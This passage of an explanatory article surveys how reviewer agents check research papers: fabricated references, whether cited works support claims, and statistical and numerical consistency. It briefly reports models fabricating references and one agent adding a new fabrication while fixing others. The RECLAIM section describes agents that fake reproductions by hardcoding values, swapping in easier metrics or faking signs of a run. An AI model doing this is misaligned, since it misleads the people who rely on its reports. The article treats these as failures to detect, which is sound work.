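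Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *CiteAudit*. One part contains 3,586 real references and 2,500 with planted errors, such as a paraphrased title, an added author or a false DOI. The other contains 2,889 real references and 467 with natural errors, collected from manuscripts and preprint sites. The researchers also built a checker that first searches references it has already verified, then the web, and then scholarly sites such as Google Scholar only if the reference is still in doubt.

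| System | Planted errors caught | Real references flagged | Natural errors caught | Real references flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit's own checker | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |

Shi and colleagues argue that the planted errors are realistic because GPTZero caught 72% of the bad references in both the constructed set and the real manuscripts. But that comparison leaves out the good references, where GPT-5.2 raised no false alarms in the constructed set and flagged nearly half in the real manuscripts. Messier formatting in the real manuscripts might explain this, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better on them than on the constructed set. The researchers also noticed that general-purpose models did not reliably search even when told to, so some of their verdicts may have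 been guesses. CiteAudit's own checker did well on both sets, though its developers also designed the test.

Neither cost nor running time is likely to stop anyone from running these checks. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, who built RefChecker, spent about four cents per paper in one scan of a conference (*Phantom References*, 2026). HalluCiteChecker takes about seven seconds per paper on a recent laptop. The main expense is the time a person spends looking at what the tool flags.

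### How common fabricated references are

*Fabricated citations*, a research letter in *The Lancet* by Topaz, Roguin and colleagues (2026, volume 407, pages 1779–1781), reports an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers in PubMed Central, a free archive. The most widely reported figures on fabricated references come from this audit. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference. This rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). A news release from the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit, gives the total as 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million verified references, or about one in 24,000.

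One in 277 is best read as a minimum. The audit left out references without identifiers and included an estimate of its precision but not its recall, as Practical Neurology notes. Zhao and colleagues found a far higher rate in the same archive. They measured how much the share of unmatched references had risen from its level before ChatGPT, and estimated that 0.27% of references were fabricated in August 2025. With an average of about 51 references per paper in their sample, that makes roughly 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The *Lancet* audit found 51 per 10,000 papers in late 2025, according to Tay. Zhao and colleagues' method can count fabrications without identifiers, but it would also count any other new kind of reference that the databases miss.

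Counts for computer science vary just as much. GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and confirmed at least 100 fabricated references across 51 of them, or about 1% (The Decoder, *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*). Stringhini and Blackburn found 36 more in the 50 papers they rechecked. Russinovich and colleagues estimate that about one in twenty NeurIPS 2025 papers has at least two likely fabrications, but their count includes citations of real papers with badly wrong author lists.

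Stricter confirmation lowers the count of fabricated references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined 464 suspicious references in computing-education papers and confirmed only 30 as fabricated. Even so, confirmed cases at the field's main conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

Peer review stops few fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues followed biology preprints to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. *GhostCite* (2026) surveyed reviewers and found that 76.7% did not check references thoroughly, which is one likely reason. Fortune (2026) reported that ICLR has since hired GPTZero to check its submissions.

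### How often models still fabricate them

Published papers contain far fewer fabricated references than raw model output, because authors remove some and find many of their references themselves. A reviewer agent that checks an author agent's draft may encounter a much higher share of fabricated references. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models to supply it without web search. In 55.4% of responses, the model named a paper that was not in any of four indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the share was 35.3%.

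Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, largely because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, it fabricated 21.3% of its references. The task was harder than most because 50 of the 69 missing references were themselves fabrications from published papers, so a real paper that fits may not exist. The newest model tested dates from May 2026, and later models may do better.

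Even when the models named a real paper with a working identifier, they got the author list right only 51.7% of the time. In the wrong lists, the first author was typically correct and the others were invented. An existence check that compares only the first author would miss these errors.

Outright invention seems to be less common when models have web search. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026, *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*) gave three models with search the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for a full reference to each in BibTeX, a common bibliography format. The models fabricated 1.8% of the details, such as page numbers, but only 50.9% of the references were entirely correct. The share of correct details fell from 92.7% for highly cited papers to 65.0% for recent ones. Every request named a real paper, so the test didn't measure how often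 the models would invent one.

Asking a model to check its own references is a poor substitute for a database search. Stringhini and Blackburn had two coding agents each write a survey paper. Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated 3 of 53 references, and Codex 5.3 fabricated 6 of 50. When told to find and fix its fabrications, Claude missed one. Codex fixed one but added another, so it still had six.

Revising references against database records makes them more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch built a tool that retrieves the official record for each paper, and had models use it to revise their first attempts. The share of fully correct references rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. Only 0.8% of the revisions made a reference worse, compared with 4.8% when the models searched and used the tool in a single step.

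## Checking that a cited work supports the claim

Turner cited the wrong paper by Vicens and Bourne. The 2009 paper he cited exists, but it is about combining teaching and research, while the sentence citing it was about agreeing on expectations with a collaborator. To catch such an error, a reviewer agent has to compare the sentence with the cited work. Two careful people can disagree about whether a work supports a sentence, so it helps to know how well people make this judgment before looking at agents.

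### How often people misstate their sources

An estimated 16.9% of citations in medical papers misstate their source, and 8.0% do so seriously. These figures come from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), which pooled 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 "quotations", meaning claims attributed to a source in any wording. In one serious error, a paper claimed that immediate memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, but cited sources that never mention the syndrome. In a minor error, a paper reported "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

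The quotation error rate varies a lot between studies, and a new study could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. The rate has not improved since the 1980s. An earlier review by the same two researchers, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), put it at 25.4%, but this isn't evidence of a later improvement, because some of the underlying studies had divided the errors by the number of references instead of quotations. That inflates the rate, since papers quote each reference 1.56 times on average. When the researchers applied their new method to the 2015 studies, they got 17.0%.

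Seven of the studies measured how far two human checkers agreed, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The average kappa was 0.73. Suppose two people check the same 100 quotations and each reports 17 errors. They would agree on about 72 quotations by chance, so a kappa of 0.73 means they agree on about 92. Each person reports about 13 of the 17 errors that the other reports. A reviewer agent that performed as well as a second person would therefore disagree with the first person about nearly one in four of the first person's findings.

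Experts sometimes agree even less. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, experts judged whether facts in summaries of cancer research matched the original title and abstract. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 is perfect. When four models on a panel of five had to accept a fact, the panel's agreement with the panel of experts was higher, at a kappa of 0.67. Pooling several opinions evens out individual mistakes, so this doesn't show that the models judge better than the experts.

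### A mouse study cited as evidence about patients

Suppose the hospital's research assistant writes that ward noise disrupts sleep and that poor sleep slows wound healing, with a citation for each claim. The second citation leads to a study of 40 mice (invented for this example). The researchers recorded how long each mouse slept and measured its wound after a week. Mice that slept less had healed less. The researchers didn't change how long the mice slept, so the study shows only a correlation. Pain from the worst wounds may have kept those mice awake.

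The reviewer agent first isolates the claim the citation has to support. Here that is only the second half of the sentence. The surrounding text is about surgical patients, so the full claim is that poor sleep slows their wound healing after surgery. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a prototype for peer reviewers that matches each citation to the part of the sentence it is cited for, then adds neighbouring sentences that rely on the same source. On eight manuscripts, the prototype matched claims to citations correctly 86% of the time.

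The citation may also be some distance from the claim. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), which traces citation mistakes in AI-written research reports, uses a model to sort sentences by whether their citation is in the same sentence, the same section or an earlier section. It also separates specific facts that lack a citation from general knowledge that doesn't need one. A tool that checks only sentences that contain a citation would skip uncited facts.

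Next, the agent obtains the paper, confirms that it has the right file and looks for relevant passages. One common method is to cut the paper into short overlapping passages and represent the meaning of each as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The software then picks the passages whose embeddings are closest to that of the claim. In the mouse study, this would probably find the sentence "Shorter sleep was associated with slower wound closure", but that sentence does not mention mice. The species and study design are in the methods section, which a search for text about sleep and healing may rank too low to retrieve.

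The agent then compares the claim with the passages. The topic and the direction of the relationship match, but the species does not, and the draft presents a correlation as a cause.

Last comes the verdict. RefVerifier offers four:

- **Supported:** the source directly confirms the claim.
- **Partially supported:** the source confirms part of it, but the claim is slightly overstated, lacks a nuance or shifts the scope.
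- **Not supported:** the source contradicts the claim.
- **Not enough information:** the tool cannot reach a confident verdict from the source.

None of these labels fits the mouse study well. The study does not contradict the draft, so "not supported" is wrong by this definition. "Partially supported" is closest, but going from a correlation in mice to an effect in people is more than a slight overstatement. A tool without a "partially supported" label would probably answer "not enough information", and a human checker might call the overstatement a serious error.

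The reviewer agent's explanation of a mismatch is more useful than the label it assigns. A good finding would state that the source reports a correlation in mice while the draft claims an effect in patients. It could suggest replacing the claim with "In mice, shorter sleep was associated with slower wound healing". The author agent then has to consider whether its argument for sending patients home still holds, since one correlation in mice is weak evidence for it.

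Adding "may" to the original sentence would not fix the problem. RefVerifier relaxes its criteria for cautious wording, so it might pass "poor sleep may slow wound healing", but readers would still assume the evidence came from people.

### Tools that researchers can use now

Turner's skill, published in December 2026, looks for both faults in the mouse example. It tells the agent to check that the citations match the reference list and that the references exist, then to find and read their full text. The agent looks for overstatement, a different population or species, numbers that differ from the source, causal claims based on correlations, and misquotations. It also checks whether the writer has confused two papers by the same authors.

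On an early draft of Turner's own article, the skill reported one major problem, a citation to the wrong Vicens and Bourne paper, and five minor ones. Most of the minor problems were about formatting, and a few were claims that were stronger than their sources. The result is promising, but it does not measure recall.

Google DeepMind's Citation Checker is part of Antigravity's Scientific Literature plugin, according to Abdullahi. The plugin also includes Dataset Curator and Paper Finder, which Google upgraded at the launch. Users can therefore collect papers, extract data and test the resulting claims in one place.

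A tool's name can mislead readers about which check it performs. *CiteCheck* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks only whether references exist, sorting them into exact matches, real papers with wrong details, and fabrications. It classified 88.9% of references correctly on the test portion of a set of 982 physics references, about two-thirds of which contained planted errors. Some of the same researchers built a separate system, DeepSciVerify, to check whether cited works support the claims.

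### When the full text is missing

A reviewer agent often cannot get the full text of a cited paper. Mocan and colleagues tried to download 992 references from 23 papers and succeeded for 57.6%. The rate was 86% in computer science and in physics, 52% in mathematics and 35% in biomedicine. Of the 421 references they could not download, 231 had no free copy. Another 113 had a free copy that their tool missed, so better searching would help somewhat. Adding two sources had already raised the biomedical rate from 21% to 35%.

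If the hospital's report has 50 biomedical references, RefVerifier would obtain a file for about 17 of them. One of those would probably be the wrong paper, because 7% of the downloaded files did not match their references.

A partial copy of a cited paper can be worse than no copy. Some reviewers who tried RefVerifier found that it had retrieved only the free first pages of a paywalled paper and then labelled the claim "not supported", when it should have warned that it could not read the source. Turner's skill can also read a local folder of PDFs, so researchers can supply papers they can access through a library.

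Many systems use the abstract instead, because abstracts are usually free. The verifier in *ScientistOne* (2026), an autonomous research system, asks a language model whether the cited work's abstract supports the claim. As *SemanticCite* (2025) points out, this can miss crucial evidence in the rest of the paper. An agent may raise a false alarm if the supporting result appears only in the body. It may also miss an error. For example, if the abstract of the mouse study ended with "poor sleep slows healing", the agent could accept the causal claim.

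In *CiteGuard*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured how often GPT-4o rejects correct citations. They gave it sentences from computer-science papers and the works those sentences cited. It accepted only 16% to 17% of the citations when it saw the cited work's abstract, and 36% to 38% when it saw the full text. Small differences in terminology were enough to mislead it. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may do much better, but the full text made a large difference.

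DeepSciVerify reads the abstract first and opens the paper only if the abstract does not settle the question. Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepSciVerify* that the abstract settled 67% of cases. The system scored 86.7% on a test of 91 claims, compared with 82.2% for the best model that saw only abstracts, a difference of about four claims. But GPT-4's score fell from 82.2% with abstracts alone to 81.3% when it handled both stages by itself.

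This design saves time, but the system accepts a claim without opening the paper if the abstract appears to support it. It would therefore miss any limitation that the abstract leaves out.

### Accuracy by verdict

An overall accuracy figure may not show which mistakes a checker makes. Sadeghi and colleagues gave several models 565 claims, each with an abstract, and measured how often the models chose each verdict when it was correct.

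| Model | Supported | Contradicted | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81% | 86% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 90% | 56% |

Claude's weakness is more worrying for a reviewer agent. Claude said the abstract supported the claim in 34% of the cases where the abstract did not settle the question. GPT-5.4 tended to make the opposite mistake. It recognised 81% of the undecided cases but only 62% of the supported ones, and called most of the other supported cases undecided. That takes more of a person's time but hides fewer bad citations. DeepSciVerify therefore uses GPT-5.4 to check the abstract, where an undecided answer only means that the system opens the paper.

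The figures for contradicted claims are probably too high. A language model made these claims by negating real citation sentences, so "sleep loss slows healing" might become "sleep loss does not slow healing". When people misread a paper, their errors are rarely so obvious. Mocan and colleagues tested RefVerifier on the same collection and concluded that the obvious negations had inflated its score.

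When the researchers supplied the relevant passages, RefVerifier correctly judged 72% of citations from real biomedical papers, compared with 91% of claims that experts had written for a test. These figures count "partially supported" as "supported".

The tool was even less accurate when it had to find the passages itself. On 100 of the biomedical citations, the best setting was right 73% of the time with the supplied passages and 64% with the three passages that the tool chose. The tool found the relevant evidence in 98% of abstracts but only 68% of full papers. Letting the model reason for longer barely changed its verdicts.

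In the complete test on eight manuscripts, RefVerifier's verdict matched a human annotator's for 71% of citations. Only one person annotated the citations, so nobody knows how often a second annotator would have agreed with the first. Most of the citations were sound, so the 71% mainly reflects how the tool treats sound citations.

Larger tests tend to rely on planted errors. BibAgent, a system by Li and colleagues, compares the citing statement with the full text of the source. According to the survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), its test contains 6,350 synthetic errors that experts checked. The survey also describes a study by Zhang and Abernethy with 250 naturally occurring pairs of statements and references. The smaller set may be the better guide to real manuscripts, because someone who plants errors has to decide in advance what errors look like.

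Some systems also use information beyond the citing sentence and its source. *Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses the network of citations between papers. A language model assesses citations using the text and the network, and the researchers then train a cheaper model to reproduce its judgments. This makes it practical to screen collections too large to send every citation to a language model at a reasonable cost.

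### The trouble with partial support

RefVerifier uses "partially supported" too often. On the biomedical citations, its accuracy falls from 72% to 32% if a partial verdict counts as "not enough information" instead of "supported". A drop that large means the tool answered "partially supported" for at least 40% of the citations where the answer key had "supported". In the test on eight manuscripts, it did the same for 25 of 118 claims.

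The 11 experienced reviewers who tried the tool also often saw partial verdicts that rested on minor differences in terminology. One reviewer would have changed about a third of these verdicts to fully supported.

A reader who has seen many such verdicts may start to ignore them and miss the mouse study. Labeling each type of mismatch separately would make this less likely. "Different species" and "correlation reported as cause" deserve attention even if the agent is unsure how serious they are, while "uses a different term" can usually wait.

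The answer keys are also not entirely reliable here. The biomedical collection groups direct contradictions with oversimplified claims, so a tool that calls an oversimplified claim "partially supported" loses a point, although a writer would probably find that label more useful than "contradicted".

### Searching for a better source

If a cited paper does not support a claim, another paper might. CiteGuard removes the citation from a passage and looks for the paper that should be cited there. It can search inside papers as well as their titles and abstracts, and retrieve more of the text surrounding the passage. This method suits errors like Turner's, because a search for a paper on successful collaboration could lead to the 2007 article.

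Choi and colleagues tested CiteGuard on 130 passages from computer-science papers, each with one citation missing. With DeepSeek-R1, it found the original reference 68.1% of the time, close to the 69.2% people achieved. With GPT-4o, it found 45.1% of the references, compared with 35.4% for an earlier agent that used the same model but had fewer ways to search. In a test on 20 biomedical passages with another model, Kimi-K2, it found 28.3%.

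When CiteGuard suggests a different paper, the original citation may still be right, because several papers can support the same claim. On the computer-science passages, Kimi-K2 found the exact reference 59.7% of the time, but human annotators accepted its first suggestion 71.6% of the time. The annotators agreed with each other in 72.7% of cases. CiteGuard's output is therefore more useful as a list of papers to consider than as a verdict on the citation.

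Giving the agent the whole paper instead of search results raised accuracy by about three percentage points but doubled the amount of text the model had to process. That may be worthwhile for the few citations an argument depends on.

### Tables, figures and groups of sources

The evidence for a claim may be in a table or a chart. Suppose the hospital's report states that 12% of patients returned within a month, and the source gives this number only in a table. When software extracts text from a PDF, the 12 can become separated from its row and column headings. A search for passages about readmission may then miss it, or the agent may match it to the wrong group of patients. If the number appears only as a bar in a chart, the extracted text may not contain it. The agent has to view the page as an image, and should answer "cannot tell" if it has not.

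Agents can also misjudge claims that have several citations. Suppose the sentence "Shorter stays are safe in Denmark, Japan and Canada" cites one study from each country. An agent that compares each study with the whole sentence would rate all three citations as partial support, although together they support the sentence fully. RefVerifier avoids this if each citation directly follows the part of the sentence it is cited for, but when the citations are grouped at the end, it assigns them all the same claim. Its test users complained that it interpreted lists item by item instead of collectively.

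Combining sources carelessly can also hide an error. If one study finds that early discharge shortens stays and another finds that shorter stays reduce infections, it does not follow that early discharge reduces infections, because the patients in the two studies may differ. The agent needs to check each source against the part of the claim it is cited for, then judge separately whether the sources together support the whole claim.

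### When the source itself is wrong

A false claim can pass a support check if the source contains the same mistake. Mocan and colleagues deliberately limit RefVerifier to checking a claim against the cited work, not against other research. They cite Greenberg, who traced an unsubstantiated claim about muscle damage through a network of 242 papers. The claim gained authority because papers kept repeating it without supporting data. Many of those citations could pass a support check because the cited paper did make the claim.

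Citing a review article instead of the original study makes this harder to notice. Baethge and Jergas estimate that 5.3% of quotations rely on a source that is only quoting another. Many researchers count these as errors, partly because second-hand claims are often wrong. For an important claim, a reviewer agent should follow the citations back to the paper that reports the data.

Retracted papers also need a separate check. A retraction usually leaves the paper's text in place, so comparing the claim with the text gives the same verdict before and after. Corrections can be just as easy to miss. DeepSciVerify rejects correction notices when it looks for the full text, so that it does not mistake a notice for the paper. This is sensible, but the system may then compare a claim with a number that the journal has since corrected. An agent can avoid both problems by looking up the DOI for retractions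 and corrections before it reads the paper.

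## Checking numbers, statistics and derivations

Some numbers in the hospital's report, such as its own median stay of 4.7 days, do not come from a cited paper. A reviewer agent has to check them against the report itself, the data or the mathematics. The table lists the available checks, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The number matches its file | The text repeats what the code produced | Whether the code produced the right number |
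| The reported numbers agree with each other | One set of data could have produced all of them | Whether any data did |
| Recomputation from the data gives the same number | This calculation on these data gives this result | Whether the calculation and the data are right |
| A search finds no case where a formula or theorem fails | It holds in the cases that the search covered | All other cases, and gaps in the proof |
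| A program accepts a formal proof | The formal statement follows from its assumptions | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |

Stronger checks also need more material. An agent can test whether a paper's numbers agree with each other using only the paper, but it needs the data to recompute them. A formal proof requires translating the argument into a programming language.

The record check matches a number to its file. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which examines papers written by AI research agents, argues that searching the files for a number alone misses the most important errors, because a real number used in the wrong place, like the hospital's 4.2, is still in the files.

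### A mean that cannot occur

Suppose 25 patients rate the discharge procedure from 1 to 5 in whole numbers, and the report gives a mean rating of 3.47. The ratings add up to a whole number, so their mean must be a multiple of 1/25, or 0.04. A total of 86 gives 3.44 and a total of 87 gives 3.48, so 3.47 is impossible and something in the report is wrong.

Brown and Heathers introduced this check in *The GRIM test* (2016). GRIM stands for Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means. A mean $m$, reported to $d$ decimal places for $n$ whole-number answers, is possible only if some whole number $k$ satisfies

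$$\text{round}\left(\frac{k}{n},\, d\right) = m$$

The test loses power as the sample grows. With 25 people, only 25 of the 100 possible two-digit endings can occur, so an incorrect mean with random decimals has a 75% chance of failing. With 80 people the chance is 20%, and with 100 or more no mean can fail. Averaging over several questions has the same effect. If each of the 25 patients had answered four questions, the possible means would be 0.01 apart, and 3.47 would be one of them.

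A failed GRIM test doesn't show what went wrong. If six of the 25 patients skipped the question, the other 19 could average 3.47 (66 divided by 19), and the only mistake would be the reported sample size. The test also gives false alarms on quantities that are not whole numbers, such as stays measured in hours and minutes. A reviewer agent should therefore report that the mean is impossible for 25 whole-number answers, not that somebody invented it.

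Brown and Heathers tried the test on 260 recent psychology articles. It could check means in only 71 of them, and 36 of those articles appeared to have at least one impossible mean.

### A p-value that does not follow

A paper that reports a significance test usually gives a test statistic, the degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) and a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. Any two of these numbers determine the third, as *Verifying the accuracy of statistical significance testing in Campbell Collaboration systematic reviews* points out. Statcheck, a free program that psychologists built years before the current language models, finds the test results in a published paper's text, recalculates each p-value from the other two numbers and compares it with the reported one.

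Suppose the hospital's report states that patients under the new procedure were more satisfied, "t(28) = 2.20, p = 0.01". The t statistic is 2.20 and there are 28 degrees of freedom. The two-sided p-value, which counts differences in either direction, is

$$p = 2\,P(T_{28} \ge 2.20) \approx 0.036$$

The reported 0.01 is therefore wrong for these inputs. Rounding cannot explain the error, since any t between 2.195 and 2.205 gives a p of about 0.036 or 0.037. A one-sided test cannot explain it either, since it would halve the p-value to 0.018, which rounds to 0.02.

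The error may be in a number other than the p-value. *Transparency, quality, and statistical consistency of meta-analytic systematic reviews*, a study protocol that uses statcheck, notes that a typing error in the test statistic or the degrees of freedom would also cause a mismatch. In this example, a t of 2.76 would give a p of 0.01, so somebody may have mistyped the t. An error in the degrees of freedom alone cannot explain the mismatch, because a t of 2.20 never gives a two-sided p below 0.027, however large the sample. A script can report the mismatch, but someone needs the original output to decide which number to correct.

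Statcheck classes an error as "gross" if it changes whether the result is statistically significant. The hospital's error is not gross, since 0.01 and 0.036 are both below the usual threshold of 0.05. If the report had given t(28) = 2.00 and p = 0.045, the recalculated p would be 0.055, and the result would no longer be significant.

### How accurate statcheck is

The best-known use of statcheck covered about 250,000 p-values in psychology journals from 1985 to 2013. Half of the articles with checkable results had at least one inconsistency, and 12.9% had a gross one, according to *Research practices and statistical reporting quality in 250 economic psychology master's theses*. Those figures depend on statcheck's accuracy, which its developers and critics have described very differently.

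*Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy*, co-written by one of statcheck's developers, reports that the program is 96.2% to 99.9% accurate. Schmidt (2016), in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, argued that it was unreliable, and a 2017 postscript supported this with the developers' own validation data. Out of 1,120 tests, statcheck correctly flagged 29 inconsistencies, raised 19 false alarms and missed an estimated 27 inconsistencies, giving a precision of 60% and a recall of 52%.

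Both descriptions can be true. Statcheck failed to recognise 435 of the 1,120 tests. If inconsistencies were as common there as in the whole set (5%), about 22 of the 27 misses were in tests it never checked. On that assumption, it made about 24 mistakes in the 685 tests it did check, for an accuracy of 96.5%. A program that never flagged anything would reach 95%, because 95% of the results are consistent.

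The lower figures are more useful for a reviewer agent, because a person who opens a statcheck finding wants to know whether it is a real error. In these data, about three in five findings are. The estimates rest on few errors, though, so another set of papers could give quite different figures.

Many of the misses come from formatting. Statcheck looks for results in the style of the American Psychological Association, and *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* found that it read 67.5% of the results that people had extracted by hand. *Evaluation of JATSdecoder as an automated text extraction tool for statistical results* reports 57.9% for a similar comparison. Of the missed results, 150 were in tables and another 201 had an extra number before the p-value, as in "F(2, 70) = 4.48, MSE = 6.61, p < .02". The p-value in that example is correct (the exact value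 is about 0.015), but statcheck would skip the result even if it were wrong.

Some of the false alarms come from corrections that statcheck doesn't account for. Suppose the hospital ran three tests and multiplied each p-value by three, a standard way to allow for the higher chance of a false positive. For t(28) = 2.20, it would correctly report a p of 0.11. Statcheck would recalculate 0.036 and flag a gross inconsistency.

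### What language models add

A language model can extract a result from a table, or notice a statement that the authors adjusted their p-values. It can also catch inconsistencies that can't be checked with a formula. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tests models with planted errors such as "significantly outperforms the baseline (p = 0.08)". Statcheck can't recalculate this p-value because the sentence contains no test statistic. Another planted error changes a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5 times in the abstract but leaves the correct value in the results.

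Code does arithmetic more reliably than models do, so Zubeldia and colleagues divide the work in their reviewer, Skepthical. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each read the paper and list numerical statements to verify, recording where each number appears. GPT-4.1 then reads the quoted passage without seeing the extracted number and reports the number printed there. This guards against numbers that the first two models misread or made up. Ordinary Python code then tests the statements that pass this check.

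GPT-5.5 then reads the whole paper again, looking for quantities whose values differ between distant parts of the text and for errors the first pass missed. The report marks these findings as not mechanically verified, so a user can tell an arithmetical contradiction from a model's judgment.

Little evidence compares language models with rule-based tools on the same naturally occurring errors. Zubeldia and colleagues measured a 91.1% detection rate for numerical errors, far above statcheck's 52% recall, but the errors in their study were planted and included many kinds that statcheck was not designed to find.

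*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, describes a test in which an agent and a human audit agreed on 86% of 340 statistical claims. They disagreed on about 48, and a third check found errors on both sides. A test that counts every disagreement as the agent's mistake will therefore understate the agent's accuracy.

### Recomputing a number from the data

Numbers can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. This would happen if the hospital's script counted missing discharge dates as stays of zero days. To catch such an error, the reviewer agent loads the patient records, writes its own code to calculate the median stay and compares the result with the 4.7 in the report.

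*PaperAnchor* (2026) describes an agent that checks each number in a paper, starting from the raw data. It distinguishes wrong numbers from unsupported ones. This is useful because a number that nobody can recompute may still be correct, and its author may only need to supply the missing file.

A matching result is convincing only if the second calculation could have come out differently. Suppose the median stay fell from 5.3 to 4.7 days, and the author agent divides the fall of 0.6 by the new value instead of the old one, reporting a fall of 12.8% when the correct figure is 11.3%. A reviewer agent that copies the formula from the author agent's script will also get 12.8%. A reviewer agent that writes its own code might get 12.8% too, if both agents run on the same model and tend to make the same mistake. Giving the reviewer agent the question and the data, but not the script, prevents it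 from copying the formula but not from making the same mistake itself.

Units cause both misses and false alarms. If the database stores stays in hours, a median of 4.7 days appears there as about 113. An agent that doesn't convert this to days will flag the correct 4.7 as an error. An agent that converts it but compares only the digits will miss the error in "a median stay of 4.7 hours". PaperAnchor counts a number with the wrong unit as wrong.

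The data may also have changed since the author agent used them. Hospitals correct discharge dates and enter late records, so a query that gave a median of 4.7 in December may give 4.8 in January. The reviewer agent would then report an error the author agent didn't make. To avoid this, the author agent can save a copy of the data with a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if the contents do. If the reviewer agent's file has a different checksum, it doesn't contain the same data.

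A reviewer agent can calculate the right value and still miss an error if its tolerance is too loose. Suppose the agent drops the rows with missing dates and gets the true median, 5.1 days, but accepts any reported value within 10%. The reported 4.7 differs from 5.1 by about 8%, so it passes. Recalculating a median from the same data gives the same result every time, so the tolerance should cover only rounding, which here is 0.05 days.

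Other results vary between runs, such as the accuracy of a machine-learning model trained from random starting values. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an audit in which authors had to declare in advance how much variation to expect and where it came from. An agent then ran the submitted code where it could and compared the output with the paper, and humans reviewed every issue it proposed. Declaring tolerances in advance prevents authors from widening them after a mismatch, but a tolerance that is too wide could still hide a real mismatch.

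A rerun can also produce the right number without doing the calculation. *RECLAIM* (2026), a test of whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, gives its grader instructions for detecting this. The grader searches the agent's code for the measured value typed in as a constant. If the digits match those in the paper, the grader requires the computation that produced them. It also confirms that the scoring code uses the specified measure and not an easier one, and looks for signs that the run took place, such as log lines, a plausible running time and files created during the run. A reviewer agent that recomputes numbers needs the same scrutiny because it has also read the number it is supposed to reproduce.

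### Testing a derivation

Some results come from a mathematical derivation rather than from data. A reviewer agent can read the derivation line by line, and it can also substitute numbers into the equations to see whether both sides agree.

Suppose the hospital compares the average stay on the same wards before and after the new procedure. To judge whether the change exceeds normal variation, it needs the variance of the difference, which measures how widely the differences spread:

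$$\text{Var}(B - A) = \text{Var}(B) + \text{Var}(A) - 2\,\text{Cov}(B, A)$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are a ward's average stay before and after, and the covariance measures how strongly long stays before are associated with long stays after. Suppose the report mistakenly puts a plus sign in front of the last term. If both variances are 4 and the covariance is 3, the correct variance is 2, but the report's formula gives 14. The standard deviation would be 3.7 days instead of 1.4, and a real fall in stays could look like noise.

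A simulation would expose the error if it included the covariance. The agent would generate pairs of numbers with these variances and this covariance, and find that the variance of their differences is about 2. If it instead generates the two numbers in each pair independently, which is simpler to program, the covariance is zero. Both formulas then give 8, so the simulation misses the error.

A good test therefore uses values for which every term affects the result. Passing many such tests does not prove a general formula, but one failure refutes it, so searching for failures is a good task for a reviewer agent. A person can usually verify a failure without reading the rest of the paper.

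### Counterexamples in 793 mathematics papers

Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, and four colleagues used this approach on arXiv papers. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to extract each paper's main theorems and search for explicit counterexamples, then had each counterexample verified and classified by severity. Gehrunger summarised the results in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

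| Worst problem found | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Edge: the intent is clear, but the literal wording has a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| No counterexample found | 35.67% | 60.58% |

Edge cases are common because mathematicians often leave obvious conditions unstated. For example, one theorem says that every graph, meaning a set of points with lines between some of them, has two points with the same number of lines. This is true of any finite graph with at least two points and at most one line between each pair, but it fails for a graph with a single point. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) gave language models randomly chosen conjectures, and one model answered one of them with a single-point graph, which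 it labelled a "literal counterexample". Reporting such gaps separately, as Gehrunger and colleagues did, keeps them from obscuring the 6% of papers with a major error.

Gehrunger thinks errors probably fell because some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. Over a quarter of arXiv papers in the later period acknowledged AI use, and many colleagues told him they now check drafts this way. He adds that part of the fall may have occurred because recent papers are partly AI-generated, and a model may have more trouble finding errors in an argument that a model wrote.

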